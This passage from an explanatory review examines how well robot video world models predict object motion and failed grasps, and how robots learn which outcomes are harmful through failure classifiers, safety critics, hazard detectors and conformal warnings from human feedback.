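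For each recording, a model received the first image and the complete list of movements, then had to generate the rest of the video without seeing another real image. Of the several scores the researchers used, two matter most here. For the *outcome* score, a language model, GPT-5.5, writes short statements about the real image at the end of each attempt, such as "The banana is on the table", and checks whether they hold in the predicted image. The *alignment* score measures how close the arm and the handled objects stay to their real positions throughout. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

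The models were far better at predicting the arm than the objects. Over the first 30 seconds with one of the robots, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for alignment on the arm and 45.4 on the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap, with both robots and with human hands. This makes sense because the arm goes more or less where the commands send it, so a model can draw it correctly with hardly any physics. The motion of a piece of fruit, however, depends on where the fingers touch it, how hard they press and how slippery it is.

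In one of the examples, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model shows it holding the fruit. A planner relying on this prediction would continue as if the grasp had worked. In another, the predicted arm follows the real one closely, but the drawer that the real robot closed stays open in the prediction. These are only examples, but the outcome scores suggest that wrong outcomes were frequent. Over whole recordings with the same robot, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 60, and the other four scored between 33 and 42.

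Models that followed the robot's motion well did not always predict the outcome well. When a task policy rather than a person controlled the robot, GE-Sim 2.0 followed the motion much better than IRASim (79 against 52), yet its outcome score was slightly lower (57 against 62, within the margin of error). All the models got worse as the prediction went on. Cosmos 3's overall score fell from 54 over the first half minute to 27 over the full two minutes. This decline matters less for stopping a spill, because the robot only needs to predict the next few seconds.

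The scores seem to rank predictions reliably. When Duan and colleagues showed 119 people pairs of predictions next to the real recording, the viewers' preferences agreed with the scores in 88–93% of comparisons. An outcome score of 60 is harder to interpret in absolute terms. In the fruit task, the statements cover every piece of fruit whose position is clear, including pieces that nobody touched, so a model that predicted no movement would still get some of the points.

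### Models that barely beat a still picture

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained world models with a "prediction" that just repeats the first image. The title refers to the cause they suspect. People who demonstrate tasks to robots mostly succeed, so the recordings rarely show what happens when a grasp is a centimetre off or the gripper closes too early.

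Each model received one image and a series of 16 actions and predicted the next 16 images, which cover about a second. The test used a simulator because it provides the exact position of every object. A tracking program followed points on the object and the gripper through the predicted video, and the researchers measured the points' average distance in pixels from their true positions. They then trained the models on their own data and measured again.

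| | Object error before training | After | Gripper error before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image repeated | 9.38 | – | 9.47 | – |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.62 | 9.54 | 7.61 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 9.63 | 2.25 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.52 | 7.42 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.51 | 5.87 | 2.12 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 8.63 | 7.06 | 6.32 | 2.59 |

Before the extra training, the best model's object error was only 10.4% lower than the repeated image's, and two models did worse than the repeated image. Cosmos 3 Nano shows the same split between arm and object seen in *WorldOracle*. Its error was 38% lower than the repeated image's for the gripper but only 3% lower for the object.

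The results for DreamDojo and LingBot-VA are weaker evidence about physics than those for the Cosmos models. Neither DreamDojo nor LingBot-VA predicted even the gripper better than a still picture would, so they may have failed to follow the commands. The researchers had added new inputs to DreamDojo for the robot's actions, and these start at zero and become useful only with training. The Cosmos models clearly followed the commands and still predicted the objects incorrectly.

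Most of the tracked points are in the view from the robot's wrist, where an object appears to move whenever the arm moves. Even for objects that moved less than half a centimetre, repeating the still image, which assumes that nothing moves, gave an average error of 7.7 pixels. A model can therefore lower its "object error" by predicting the camera's movement. The comparison is more revealing for the third of recordings in which the object moved furthest, more than about 14 millimetres. In those recordings, pretrained Cosmos 3 Nano had an error of 12.1 pixels, which was worse than the 10.4 pixels from repeating the still image.

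### Adding failures to the training data

To fill the gap in the recordings, Zhao and colleagues built Reforge, a dataset of 62,425 trajectories, all but 300 of which come from the simulator. They started from successful grasps and spoiled them in a controlled way, by shifting the gripper in 51,964 cases, turning it in 5,720 and changing when it closed in 4,356. They left another 85 grasps unchanged.

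Many of the altered grasps still worked, and the researchers count 13,577 of the simulated trajectories as related to failure. The simulator also recorded events such as the object tilting (22,231 trajectories) or losing contact with the fingers at some point (26,459). The remaining 300 trajectories are real failures that the researchers produced with a remote-controlled robot arm.

The models trained on about 25,600 short segments from the simulated part of the data, 45% of them related to failure, using a loss with two added terms. The first counts errors around the object and fingers separately, because they fill only a small part of each image and get little weight in a loss over the whole image. The second trains the model's internal features to locate the same spot on an object's surface from one image to the next.

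Cosmos 3 Nano's object error fell by 28.2%. Most of this came from the data, since training on the same segments with the ordinary loss lowered the error by 24.9%. For the objects that moved furthest, the error fell from 12.1 to 8.7 pixels, making the model more accurate than the still picture for the first time.

But the data did not help every model. DreamDojo got better at predicting the gripper, but its error on objects rose by 21%. The data was meant to teach failure, yet Cosmos 3 Nano improved more on recordings without a failure (by 37%) than on those with one (by 21%), and failed grasps were still harder to predict after training.

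Some of the gain probably came from practice in the simulator rather than from examples of failure. The models had trained largely on real video, so any simulator data would help them get used to its images and its robot. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they trained copies of Cosmos 3 Nano on 1,536 segments each and varied only the mixture of segments. The table shows the average object error in pixels when the gripper closes without securing the object, touches it while still open, or holds it successfully.

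| Training segments | Closed without securing | Touched while open | Held successfully | All test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only successful holding | 12.78 | 7.21 | **7.09** | 7.70 |
| Half holding, half closed without securing | **10.48** | **6.27** | 7.33 | **7.06** |
| Half holding, half touched while open | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 | 7.31 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 7.25 |

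Training on successful holding alone lowered the overall error from 9.07 to 7.70, and replacing half of those segments with failures lowered it further to 7.06. More than half of the gain in this experiment therefore came without any failed grasps. Failed contact taught the model how an object reacts when fingers push, tip or squeeze it, while successful holding taught it that an object in a firm grip stays there. The model trained only on successful holding predicted this slightly better than the others, perhaps just because it had seen twice as many examples.

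A robot that has to keep sweets in a bag should train on recordings of both spills and good grasps. If it has only seen bags that stay full, it won't have learned how sweets fall out. If it has seen too few good grasps, it may predict spills that wouldn't happen and so not lift the bag.

### What the real videos show

The 28.2% applies to simulation. For real recordings, where the object's exact position at each moment is unknown, Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the predicted images resembled the real ones, not object motion. They used 200 recordings from DROID, an existing collection of robot data, and 100 of their real failures. Cosmos 3 Nano's similarity score rose by 1.04 decibels on DROID and 0.68 decibels on the failures, which means squared pixel error fell by roughly 21% and 14%.

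This is encouraging, because the extra training contained no real images. But a score over the whole image mostly reflects the background and the arm. On another similarity measure, which has a maximum of 1 for identical images, the extra training raised the model's score on the real failures from 0.860 to 0.867. Simply repeating the first image scored 0.861. The improvement could come from predicting the gripper better, the object better, or both.

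A language model also checked for visible defects, and the trained Cosmos 3 Nano passed in every real recording. This check cannot detect wrong physics, because the evaluator never sees what really happened and is told that missed grasps and lack of movement are not defects, and even that a "smooth frozen video can be normal". It is plausible that a model learns how real objects move from failures in a simulator, but these results don't establish it.

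### Two actions from the same start

Suppose a gentle pull moves the bag 4 cm and a hard pull moves it 10 cm. A model that predicts 7 cm for both pulls misses the entire effect of pulling harder, while a model that predicts 7 cm for the gentle pull and 13 cm for the hard one gets that effect exactly right. Both models are off by 3 cm on each pull, so the usual error is the same for both.

Zhao and colleagues therefore collected 100 pairs of recordings that begin with the same image and continue with different actions. In one pair, a marker slips out of the gripper in the first recording, and the gripper lifts it in the second. Let $D$ be the difference between the two real videos, pixel by pixel, and $\hat{D}$ the difference between the two predicted ones. The error in the predicted difference is

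$$\text{mean}\left[(\hat{D} - D)^2\right]$$

The error is the mean over all pixels and all predicted images, given here in thousandths. A still picture, which predicts no difference between the two actions, had an error of 6.06. Pretrained Cosmos 3 Nano had a higher error of 7.35 because it predicted differences between the actions, but these were less accurate than predicting none. After training on the new data, its error fell by 43.3% to 4.17.

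That is a large improvement, but the measure counts every pixel, including those that show the arm. The two actions move the arm differently, so a model that draws the arm correctly gets much of the difference right. On the same pairs, the error for the gripper fell from 5.87 to 2.31 pixels, and the error for the object fell from 10.68 to 8.02, compared with 9.16 for the still picture. The model clearly became more responsive to the robot's actions, but it is harder to say how much better it became at distinguishing a slip from a lift.

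### Must a model act to learn physics?

The robots' recordings all took work to collect, while internet video is free and plentiful, so it would help if a robot could learn most of its physics from video before it ever moves. Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *WoW* that models trained on internet video learn how the world looks and which events tend to go together, but that real physical intuition requires large amounts of interaction. They compare this with children, who learn by handling things.

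To test this hypothesis, the researchers trained WoW, a video model with 14 billion parameters, on 2 million recordings of 12 kinds of robot performing 5,275 tasks. On their own benchmark of 606 examples, WoW did best of the models they compared and scored 80% for following physical laws. They call this systematic evidence for the hypothesis.

WoW's benchmark results are limited evidence that it learned physics from interaction. The benchmark consists of robot scenes, and WoW was trained on 2 million robot videos, so its advantage may come from familiarity with robots. WoW also builds on visual features that another model learned by self-supervised training, so it did not learn everything from interaction. A vision-language model can further improve its results by identifying flaws in a generated video and rewriting the instruction to get a better one.

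WoW also learned from recordings of robots acting, without acting itself. Its video generator starts from an image and a written instruction, and a separate inverse model then computes the movements. One could reasonably describe this as watching robots. Chi and colleagues report that the model still produces unstable results and "physical hallucinations", so 2 million recordings were not sufficient even if interaction is necessary.

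The evidence that models can learn physics by watching video also has problems. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys is the most impressive result, but most of that success does not carry over to IntPhys 2. More video does not obviously help. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours, did worse than V-JEPA on IntPhys and only slightly better on IntPhys 2. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) questions developers' claims that models of this kind have learned physics from visual statistics alone. Ordinary video is also less passive than it sounds, because it shows many actions and their results, such as people opening, pouring and dropping things.

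The strongest practical result for learning by watching is the robot control that Assran and colleagues achieved with V-JEPA 2, which was trained almost entirely on internet video. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of interaction data was enough for that model. Some was still needed because internet video without motor commands cannot teach a model what a particular command will do.

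Comparing WoW with V-JEPA 2 is inconclusive because they differ in data, size, design and benchmark. *WorldOracle* scores different models on the same recordings, but differences in their training can still mislead. GE-Sim 2.0 beat Cosmos 3, which has 16 billion parameters to GE-Sim's 2 billion. However, GE-Sim 2.0 had already trained on a robot closely related to one of the two test robots. In the first half minute, it led the next best model by 20 points on that test robot and by 7 on the other. Familiarity with the robot probably explains part of what looks like a better grasp of physics.

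A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same videos, give only one of them the robot's commands, and score both on a benchmark that neither team designed. The experiment with different mixtures of holding and failed contact comes closer to this than the comparisons between whole systems, because it fixes the model and the amount of data. Training on data that was half failures gave an overall object error 8% lower than training on data with no failures, so the content of the recordings matters. The experiment doesn't show that the model has to choose the actions itself. Someone else's failed grasps may work just as well if the recordings include the commands.

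Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, ask whether larger models and more video will be enough to learn physics or will hit a limit that only interaction can overcome. They conclude that "the jury is still out". That still seems right for physics in general. For predicting the effects of a robot's own actions, the evidence favours training on a lot of video, then on a modest amount of interaction that includes failures.

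### Learned laws or remembered cases

Kang and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection to video models. A model may predict well by copying what happened in similar training cases, without learning any physical law. Its predictions would look the same as those of a model that had learned the law, until a situation fell outside the range of the training data. For example, if every recorded pull on the bag was either very slow or moderately fast, a model that had learned how force and weight produce motion could predict the effect of a violent jerk, while a model that copies would predict the effect of a moderately fast pull.

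The same question comes up for people, because a model that relies on a few dozen remembered collisions can imitate their judgments about colliding objects. For a robot, the answer directly affects safety, because accidents tend to be unusual and a predictor that relies on remembered examples may get them wrong.

Later work has tried to design tests that a model cannot pass by copying its training data. Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, which gives a model the start of a video and has it predict the rest, in scenes chosen to differ from common training material. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about videos in words, on more than 3,300 problems with numerical answers. The models' answers often sounded plausible but were numerically wrong, and the models relied more on knowledge of the world from training than on the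 video. This supports the objection, but only for models that answer questions. A model trained to predict motion may behave differently.

Some results from *Beyond the Happy Path* are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the model relies on remembering how each particular object moves. After training, Cosmos 3 Nano's error was 6.4 pixels on objects missing from the new training data and 6.6 pixels on objects included in it. Before training, the missing objects had been harder to predict, with an error of 9.9 pixels against 8.7.

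The researchers also left whole types of action out of the training data. They trained one copy of the model on grasps with a shifted gripper and grasps with altered timing, but none with a turned gripper. On test recordings with a turned gripper, its error was 7.03 pixels, down from 8.15 before training. A copy trained on the same number of segments, a third of them with a turned gripper, had the same error. Leaving out shifted grasps did not worsen predictions for shifted grasps either. If the model could only copy cases of the same type, both omissions should have increased its error.

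One can still reasonably defend the objection. A shifted gripper and a turned one both end up pushing, tipping or missing the object, so the model may have relied on similar cases that were labelled differently. The unfamiliar objects also came from the same simulator, with the same gripper and movements of a few centimetres at most. These tests show that the model can apply what it learned to similar situations. A robot needs that ability, but it falls short of knowing a physical law.

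The safety system trained on a Skittles bag failed with two kinds of stiffer M&M's bags, which shows that learning can fail to transfer even to similar objects. To find out whether a model has learned more than the individual cases in its training data, researchers would have to vary quantities such as stiffness, weight and speed well beyond the training range and check whether the predicted motion changes by the right amount.

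## Teaching a robot which outcomes are harmful

Suppose two robots have the same world model, and both predict that a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag will put 40 sweets on the table. The first robot has to put the bag away without making a mess, while the second has to empty it so that someone can sort the sweets by colour. That outcome is an accident for the first robot and a success for the second, and a more accurate prediction would not change that.

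*BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) describes a wheeled robot that learned to predict how bumpy a route would be and chose routes using a score that its users wrote. When the score penalized bumps, the average bumpiness of its routes was 8.7. When the users removed that penalty, the average rose to 15.0, although the robot could predict bumps just as well as before. A comparison robot that had never learned about bumps averaged 13.3.

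The predictor lacks a label $c$, which is 1 if harm has happened and 0 if it hasn't. The situations labelled 1 make up the *failure set*, and a *failure classifier* is a learned function that recognises them from a latent state. Getting the labels is harder than training the classifier, which is routine once the labels exist.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to collect come from the robot's own sensors. An accelerometer registers a jolt when the robot hits something, so a program can later mark every collision in the recordings without a person reviewing them. But sensors only measure physical quantities, and someone still has to decide which values count as harm. Kahn and colleagues needed two definitions of a collision. In built-up areas, they counted one whenever the robot's lidar, which measures distances with a laser, found an obstacle very close, because they didn't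 want the robot to damage property. Off-road, the lidar registered grass as an obstacle, so they looked for a sudden drop in the robot's motion instead. Neither definition would detect other kinds of outcome, such as a few sweets landing on a table.

A simulator tracks every object's exact position, so it can label events that a real robot's sensors would often miss, such as a held cup brushing against a shelf. However, it labels only events that someone has written a rule for, and it can produce only events that someone has programmed. A simulated mug that falls off a table lands in one piece unless the simulator includes breakage.

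People can label harm without defining it. Nakamura and colleagues marked visible spills by hand. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watched simulated flights of a small drone and stopped any that looked unsafe. Some of the stopped flights had only passed too close above a table, which a collision sensor would never have marked. But people are slow, can only judge what they can see, and disagree with each other. If two people label the flights, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a warning system from each person's labels and checking how many of the other person's unsafe cases it catches. If it catches too few, the robot can keep both systems and respond to a warning from either.

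A vision-language model could take over some of this work, because its training material describes many kinds of accident. However, judging whether a list of motor commands is about to cause an accident is much harder than recognising one in a picture. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on this harder task, and they mostly missed collisions that followed from the joint commands of a two-armed robot. When the robot held a knife near a person's hand, the models' judgements were based on the knife and took too little account of where the hand was.

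### Two robots that labelled their own accidents

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a cheap hobby drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. The drone took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and picked another direction. This took about 40 hours of flying.

The drone's accelerometer marked the moment of each collision. A program then labelled images from the first part of each flight "far from a collision" and those from the last part "near a collision", and discarded the images in between. A neural network learned to tell the two groups apart from a single camera image, which amounts to predicting whether it is safe to keep flying straight. To steer, the drone also ran the network on the left and right parts of the image and turned towards the side that scored as safer.

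The researchers compared the drone with three alternatives: flying in the best possible straight line, steering by distances that another network estimated from the camera image, and having a human pilot steer using only that image. The table gives the average distance in metres flown before a collision, over five flights in each place. The drone had trained in the two places marked with an asterisk.

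| | Best straight line | Estimated distances | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor* | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance* | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Same hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Hall with right-angled turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

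The most telling case is the glass door, which the network that estimated distances treated as open space. The crash-trained drone had flown into glass before and may have learned what it looks like. Gandhi and colleagues say the drone also copes with moving people, but their descriptions of the six test environments don't mention any.

Splitting flights into "near" and "far" throws away information about how near the collision is. *Collision Replay* (2021) trained a model to predict the number of steps until a collision and compared it with copies trained only on near/far labels. The step-counting model was slightly better even at telling near from far. On a score where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.86 against 0.85 when "near" meant within two steps of a collision, and 0.66 against 0.62 when it meant within eight.

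The robot in *BADGR* learned to predict the consequences of whole sequences of actions. It drove itself for 42 hours, 34 in built-up areas and 8 off-road, making random turns. A program then used the sensor readings to label collisions, bumps and positions. From this data, the robot trained a model that takes a camera image and a list of planned movements and predicts them for each future step. To choose a route, it compared many plans using a score its users had written. If the model predicted a collision, every penalty in the score went to its maximum, so that a smooth ride could not make up for a crash.

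In a built-up area, the robot reached its goal in all 25 runs. A robot that steered by lidar did too. Off-road, however, the lidar robot sometimes stopped when it was surrounded by grass, because it treated all of it as solid. The first robot had learned from driving through grass that some of it was passable. When Kahn and colleagues moved their robot to a new area, it crashed on every attempt at first. After it collected three more hours of its own data there, it succeeded on every attempt.

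Kahn and colleagues state that with this method, a robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and can measure with its own sensors, and that even the bad experiences must be acceptable. They were acceptable for a sturdy 17-kilogram vehicle that could usually back away from whatever it hit. Kahn and colleagues tested the method only in places without moving people or cars.

### Estimating harm before it happens

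A failure classifier recognises a spill only once the sweets are on the table, which is too late to prevent it. A *safety critic* estimates the probability that an action will lead to harm later. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it with the equation

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action, $c_t$ is the label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen next. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to harm further in the future. If harm has already happened, $c_t$ is 1, the second term is 0, and $Q$ is 1. Otherwise $Q$ is $\gamma$ times the next step's average value.

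Suppose a recording has three steps. The robot grips the closed end of the bag, pulls it up sharply, and the sweets end up on the table. Only the last step is labelled 1. In this example, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the critic's initial estimate for every step is 0. Each round of training recalculates every value from the previous round's estimates.

| | Grip | Pull | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
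| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The warning moves back one step per round. In round 3, the value of the grip becomes 0 + 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The critic learns that the grip and the pull are dangerous from the one labelled spill and the order of events, so nobody has to label either action.

Now suppose that only half of the recorded pulls end in a spill, and the other half end with a full bag safely back on the table, where $Q$ is 0. Training on squared error gives the pull a value of 0.45, the average of 0.9 and 0, and the grip a value of 0.405. Averaging is right for a critic because the average of a yes-or-no outcome is a probability, whereas it made a model that predicts a single future produce a spill of 10 sweets, which never happens.

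With $\gamma$ equal to 1, $Q$ would be the probability that harm ever happens. A smaller $\gamma$ lowers the critic's value for harm that is further in the future. At 0.9, harm that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of only 0.12, and for a robot that acts 15 times a second, 20 steps is just over a second.

A critic's estimate also depends on how the robot behaves after the action. A grip on the closed end may have a high value only because this particular robot tends to pull too hard afterwards. A gentler robot could use the same grip safely. (Situations in which harm has become unavoidable whatever the robot does are a separate matter.)

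### Limiting the damage while a robot learns

A robot that learns by trial and error will try some dangerous actions. A common remedy is to subtract points for every accident, but the robot must then weigh accidents against success. The simulated robot that toppled red blocks to reach a green one had trained with such a penalty.

Thananjeyan and colleagues separate the two goals. One policy learns only to do the task, and a *recovery policy* learns only to lower the critic's estimate of risk. Whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a chosen limit, the recovery policy acts instead. With a limit of 0.3, for example, the robot would already reject the grip with an estimated risk of 0.405.

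If the task policy proposes a hard pull and the recovery policy replaces it with a gentle one, the recording contains only the gentle pull, so the task policy never learns that proposing a hard pull does not advance the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action together with the result of the action that replaced it. Without this change, the robot rarely completed the task.

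The critic needs examples of harm before the robot starts. For tasks that involved moving around obstacles, the researchers placed the robot in various spots and drove it at the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a simulated arm had to lift a red block out from among others without toppling any, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements once it was close. They used 20,000 recorded steps for this task, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse without this preparation.

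The method didn't prevent every accident. According to Feldman and colleagues, the prepared data contained several hundred states in which a violation had already occurred. More violations followed while the robot learned. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when they happened, which suggests that the critic had often detected the danger but the robot failed to escape it.

Recovery RL scored 2–20 times higher than the next best method on a combined measure of success and safety in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles. The score is the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, five times the score of a robot with 99 successes and 49 violations, but it has still had nine accidents. That many may be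 acceptable if the robot only topples blocks. The real-robot result comes from only three runs per method.

### Causing accidents on purpose

Recordings of successful demonstrations contain few accidents, and waiting for accidents is slow. If one lift in 1,000 spills, a robot needs about 25,000 lifts to collect 25 spills. Shan and colleagues instead altered successful demonstrations so that they went wrong. Most of their data comes from two simulators, RoboTwin 2.0 and LIBERO, and a small part from a real UR7e robot arm.

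Their program starts from a saved moment in a demonstration and alters the next action chunk, a sequence of 16 commands that lasts about a second. Some alterations are general, such as shifting the movement, speeding it up, delaying one arm or repeating an outdated command. Others are designed to cause a particular accident, such as lowering the gripper's target into the table, or opening the gripper slightly while it carries an object so that the object slips out. The simulator then runs the altered chunk and records contacts, object heights and the time of each event.

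The label depends on what happened, not on how the program altered the chunk. An altered movement that happens to cause no harm gets a safe label. The researchers distinguish four types of hazard:

- Unintended contact, when the robot or something it holds hits the table, another object or the robot itself.
- Loss of support, when an object falls because the robot released it too early, let it slip or failed to hang it up properly.
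- General motion errors, in which one of the general alterations leads to a contact, a fall or a movement beyond the robot's limits.
- Semantic danger, when the meaning of the objects matters. Examples are a knife that makes contact with someone's hand and anything sharp that gets closer than 5 cm to a model animal.

Near misses and failed tasks do not count as hazards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed ambiguous cases, and the researchers dropped those that remained unclear. People checked the labels from the real robot. The dataset has 25,434 labelled examples, 29% of them hazardous. Two people judged a random sample of 300 without knowing the labels, and their judgments agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

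The researchers used this data to train Safe-Guard, a small network that checks each chunk before the robot carries it out. The robot's task policy is a world-action model, so it can already generate a rough image of how the scene would look after a proposed chunk. Safe-Guard receives this image, the current camera images, the robot's position and the chunk's 16 commands. It outputs a risk score for each command and one for the whole chunk, and the highest of these is the final score. The whole-chunk score catches dangers that build up gradually, such as a slow slip. If the final score is too high, the robot retreats a little and plans again.

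The imagined picture helped most with falling objects. On a validation set, it raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for losses of support but only 2.6 for contacts. This makes sense because the commands are often enough to predict that an arm will hit the table, while a slip is visible only in the result.

#### Did it prevent accidents?

In simulation, Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on four tasks from its training data, running each task 100 times in new scenes. Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot completed its tasks about as often as it did without the system. A competing monitor, which the researchers modeled on an earlier system called ContactGuard, reduced the share to 15.3%. On four tasks missing from the training data, Safe-Guard was less effective, reducing hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%.

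A robot that keeps retreating will have fewer accidents even if it retreats at the wrong moments, so the researchers also tested rejecting chunks at random, at the same rate as Safe-Guard. In a smaller set of trials in varied scenes, random rejection reduced hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 10.0%, which shows that it had learned which chunks to reject.

A hand-written collision check with access to the exact shape and position of everything in the simulator prevented most contacts but few losses of support. Out of 400 trials, it reduced the number with a contact from 52 to 11, but the number with a loss of support only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced losses of support to 25. The two outcomes together occurred in 10.8% of Safe-Guard's trials, or about 43, which leaves roughly 18 with a contact, so the hand-written check was probably better at preventing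 collisions.

On the real arm, the researchers set up three dangerous scenarios with 20 layouts each and adapted Safe-Guard using 258 checked examples from that robot. Safe-Guard reduced the number of runs with hazards from 43 of 60 to 6. Hazards remained in 11 runs with the ContactGuard-style monitor, 13 with Safe-Guard without imagined pictures, and 19 with a collision check based on a depth camera. These counts are the study's most convincing result because two observers made them from video without knowing which system was running. In 60 runs without any obstacle, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms. That rate would matter more in a kitchen where real hazards are rare than in these scenarios, which were staged to be dangerous.

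#### How it compares with general-purpose models

The researchers also wrote 300 test questions about whether a proposed chunk would cause a hazard. The scores below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe chunks accepted. Guessing would score about 50%.

| | 300 questions | Four unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 94.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the hazard data | 91.1% | 73.7% |
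| Small network without images | 78.7% | 60.6% |
| Collision check with exact geometry | 75.3% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | – |

The general-purpose models were given the camera images, the robot's position and an explanation of the commands, but no imagined pictures, no drawing of the gripper's path, no rules for what counts as a hazard and no examples. With more information and one example of each category, the best of them reached 81.0%. The earlier comparison therefore does not show that general-purpose models contain less knowledge about danger than a network with 1.7 million parameters.

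The same team built the detector and the test. The test questions use different scenes from the training data, but they come from the same pipeline and follow the same labelling rules. Safe-Guard's training data included thousands of near misses labelled as safe. A general model that labelled a near miss as dangerous would lose points for an answer many people would accept.

A small network that saw only the robot's position and the commands, with no images, beat every untrained general model. A model can evidently answer many of the questions by recognising suspicious commands in familiar tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model, came within about three points of Safe-Guard after training on the same data, although it had the advantage of seeing the imagined pictures and the gripper's path. Most of Safe-Guard's lead over the general models therefore seems to come from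 the hazard data and the extra inputs rather than its design.

On unfamiliar tasks, Safe-Guard's score dropped to 75.9%, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. I would put more weight on this score than on the 94.2% when judging how well the system has learned to recognize danger in general.

### Warnings from a few human judgements

Thousands of labelled accidents are hard to collect, so Feldman and colleagues worked with a few dozen. A person watches a robot's runs and stops any that look unsafe, and the program saves the robot's state at each stop. The robot later raises a warning whenever its current state is close enough to a saved state.

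The difficult part is deciding what "close enough" means. Feldman and colleagues use conformal calibration, a way of setting a threshold from data so that one stated error rate stays within a limit. Suppose the person has stopped nine runs. For each saved state, the program measures the distance to the nearest other saved state and sorts the results: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9. If a tenth unsafe state comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the ten places in this order. To miss at most 20% of unsafe runs, the program uses the eighth value, so the robot warns whenever it comes within a distance of 5 of a saved state. In general, with $N$ saved states and an allowed miss rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the value in position

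$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The program can also take safe runs into account by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms without affecting the guarantee.

In one simulation, a drone flew towards a goal without information about four obstacles in its way, and it crashed in 52% of its flights. With 25 recorded crashes and an allowed miss rate of 20%, the warning system prevented every collision in 50 test flights, though it interrupted many of them. In another simulation, one of the researchers watched 200 flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The system learned from compressed camera images, and its average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit.

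The guarantee limits missed warnings but not false alarms, and it holds on average over many possible training sets, not for each one. It also counts a warning as successful even if it comes only at the moment the person would have stopped the robot. For the bag of sweets, that person would have to stop the run before the hard pull, because a warning during the spill would be useless.

The guarantee also depends on future accidents resembling the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested this by leaving crashes on one side of the room out of the recorded data. The system missed more crashes the more often the drone then started on that side. When a quarter of the training flights started there, the miss rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

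They also compared their method with a safety critic trained on the same 25 crashes. When the drone responded to warnings by steering towards a previously recorded safe flight, it crashed in 14% of flights. With the critic, it crashed in 50%, hardly better than with no protection. The researchers suspect that the recovery policy found actions that the critic wrongly rated as safe because its training data contained nothing like them. The comparison is not entirely fair to Recovery RL, which normally starts with several hundred unsafe states and keeps learning afterwards, but it suggests that a critic is a poor choice when examples of harm are scarce.

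Even this data-efficient method needs some examples of accidents. With $N$ unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, which is 3.8% for 25 examples. Guaranteeing 1% takes 99 examples, which is feasible for simulated drone crashes but not for real burns.

### Hazards that interaction teaches poorly

Under Kahn and colleagues' conditions, a robot can learn only from harm it can experience, measure and tolerate, which rules out many of the hazards that matter most in a home. Delayed harm is also harder to learn from, because a robot can easily connect a crash with the movement just before it but not an illness with something it did that morning. The table applies these conditions to four hazards.

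| | Can the robot sense the harm? | How soon does it appear? | Can the robot practise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped cup | Yes | Within a second | Yes, with cheap cups |
| Scald | The spill, but not the burn | Within seconds | Only with cold water |
| Toxic fumes | Not with a camera | Minutes or hours later | No |
| Child's hand | Contact, but perhaps not injury | Often at once | No |

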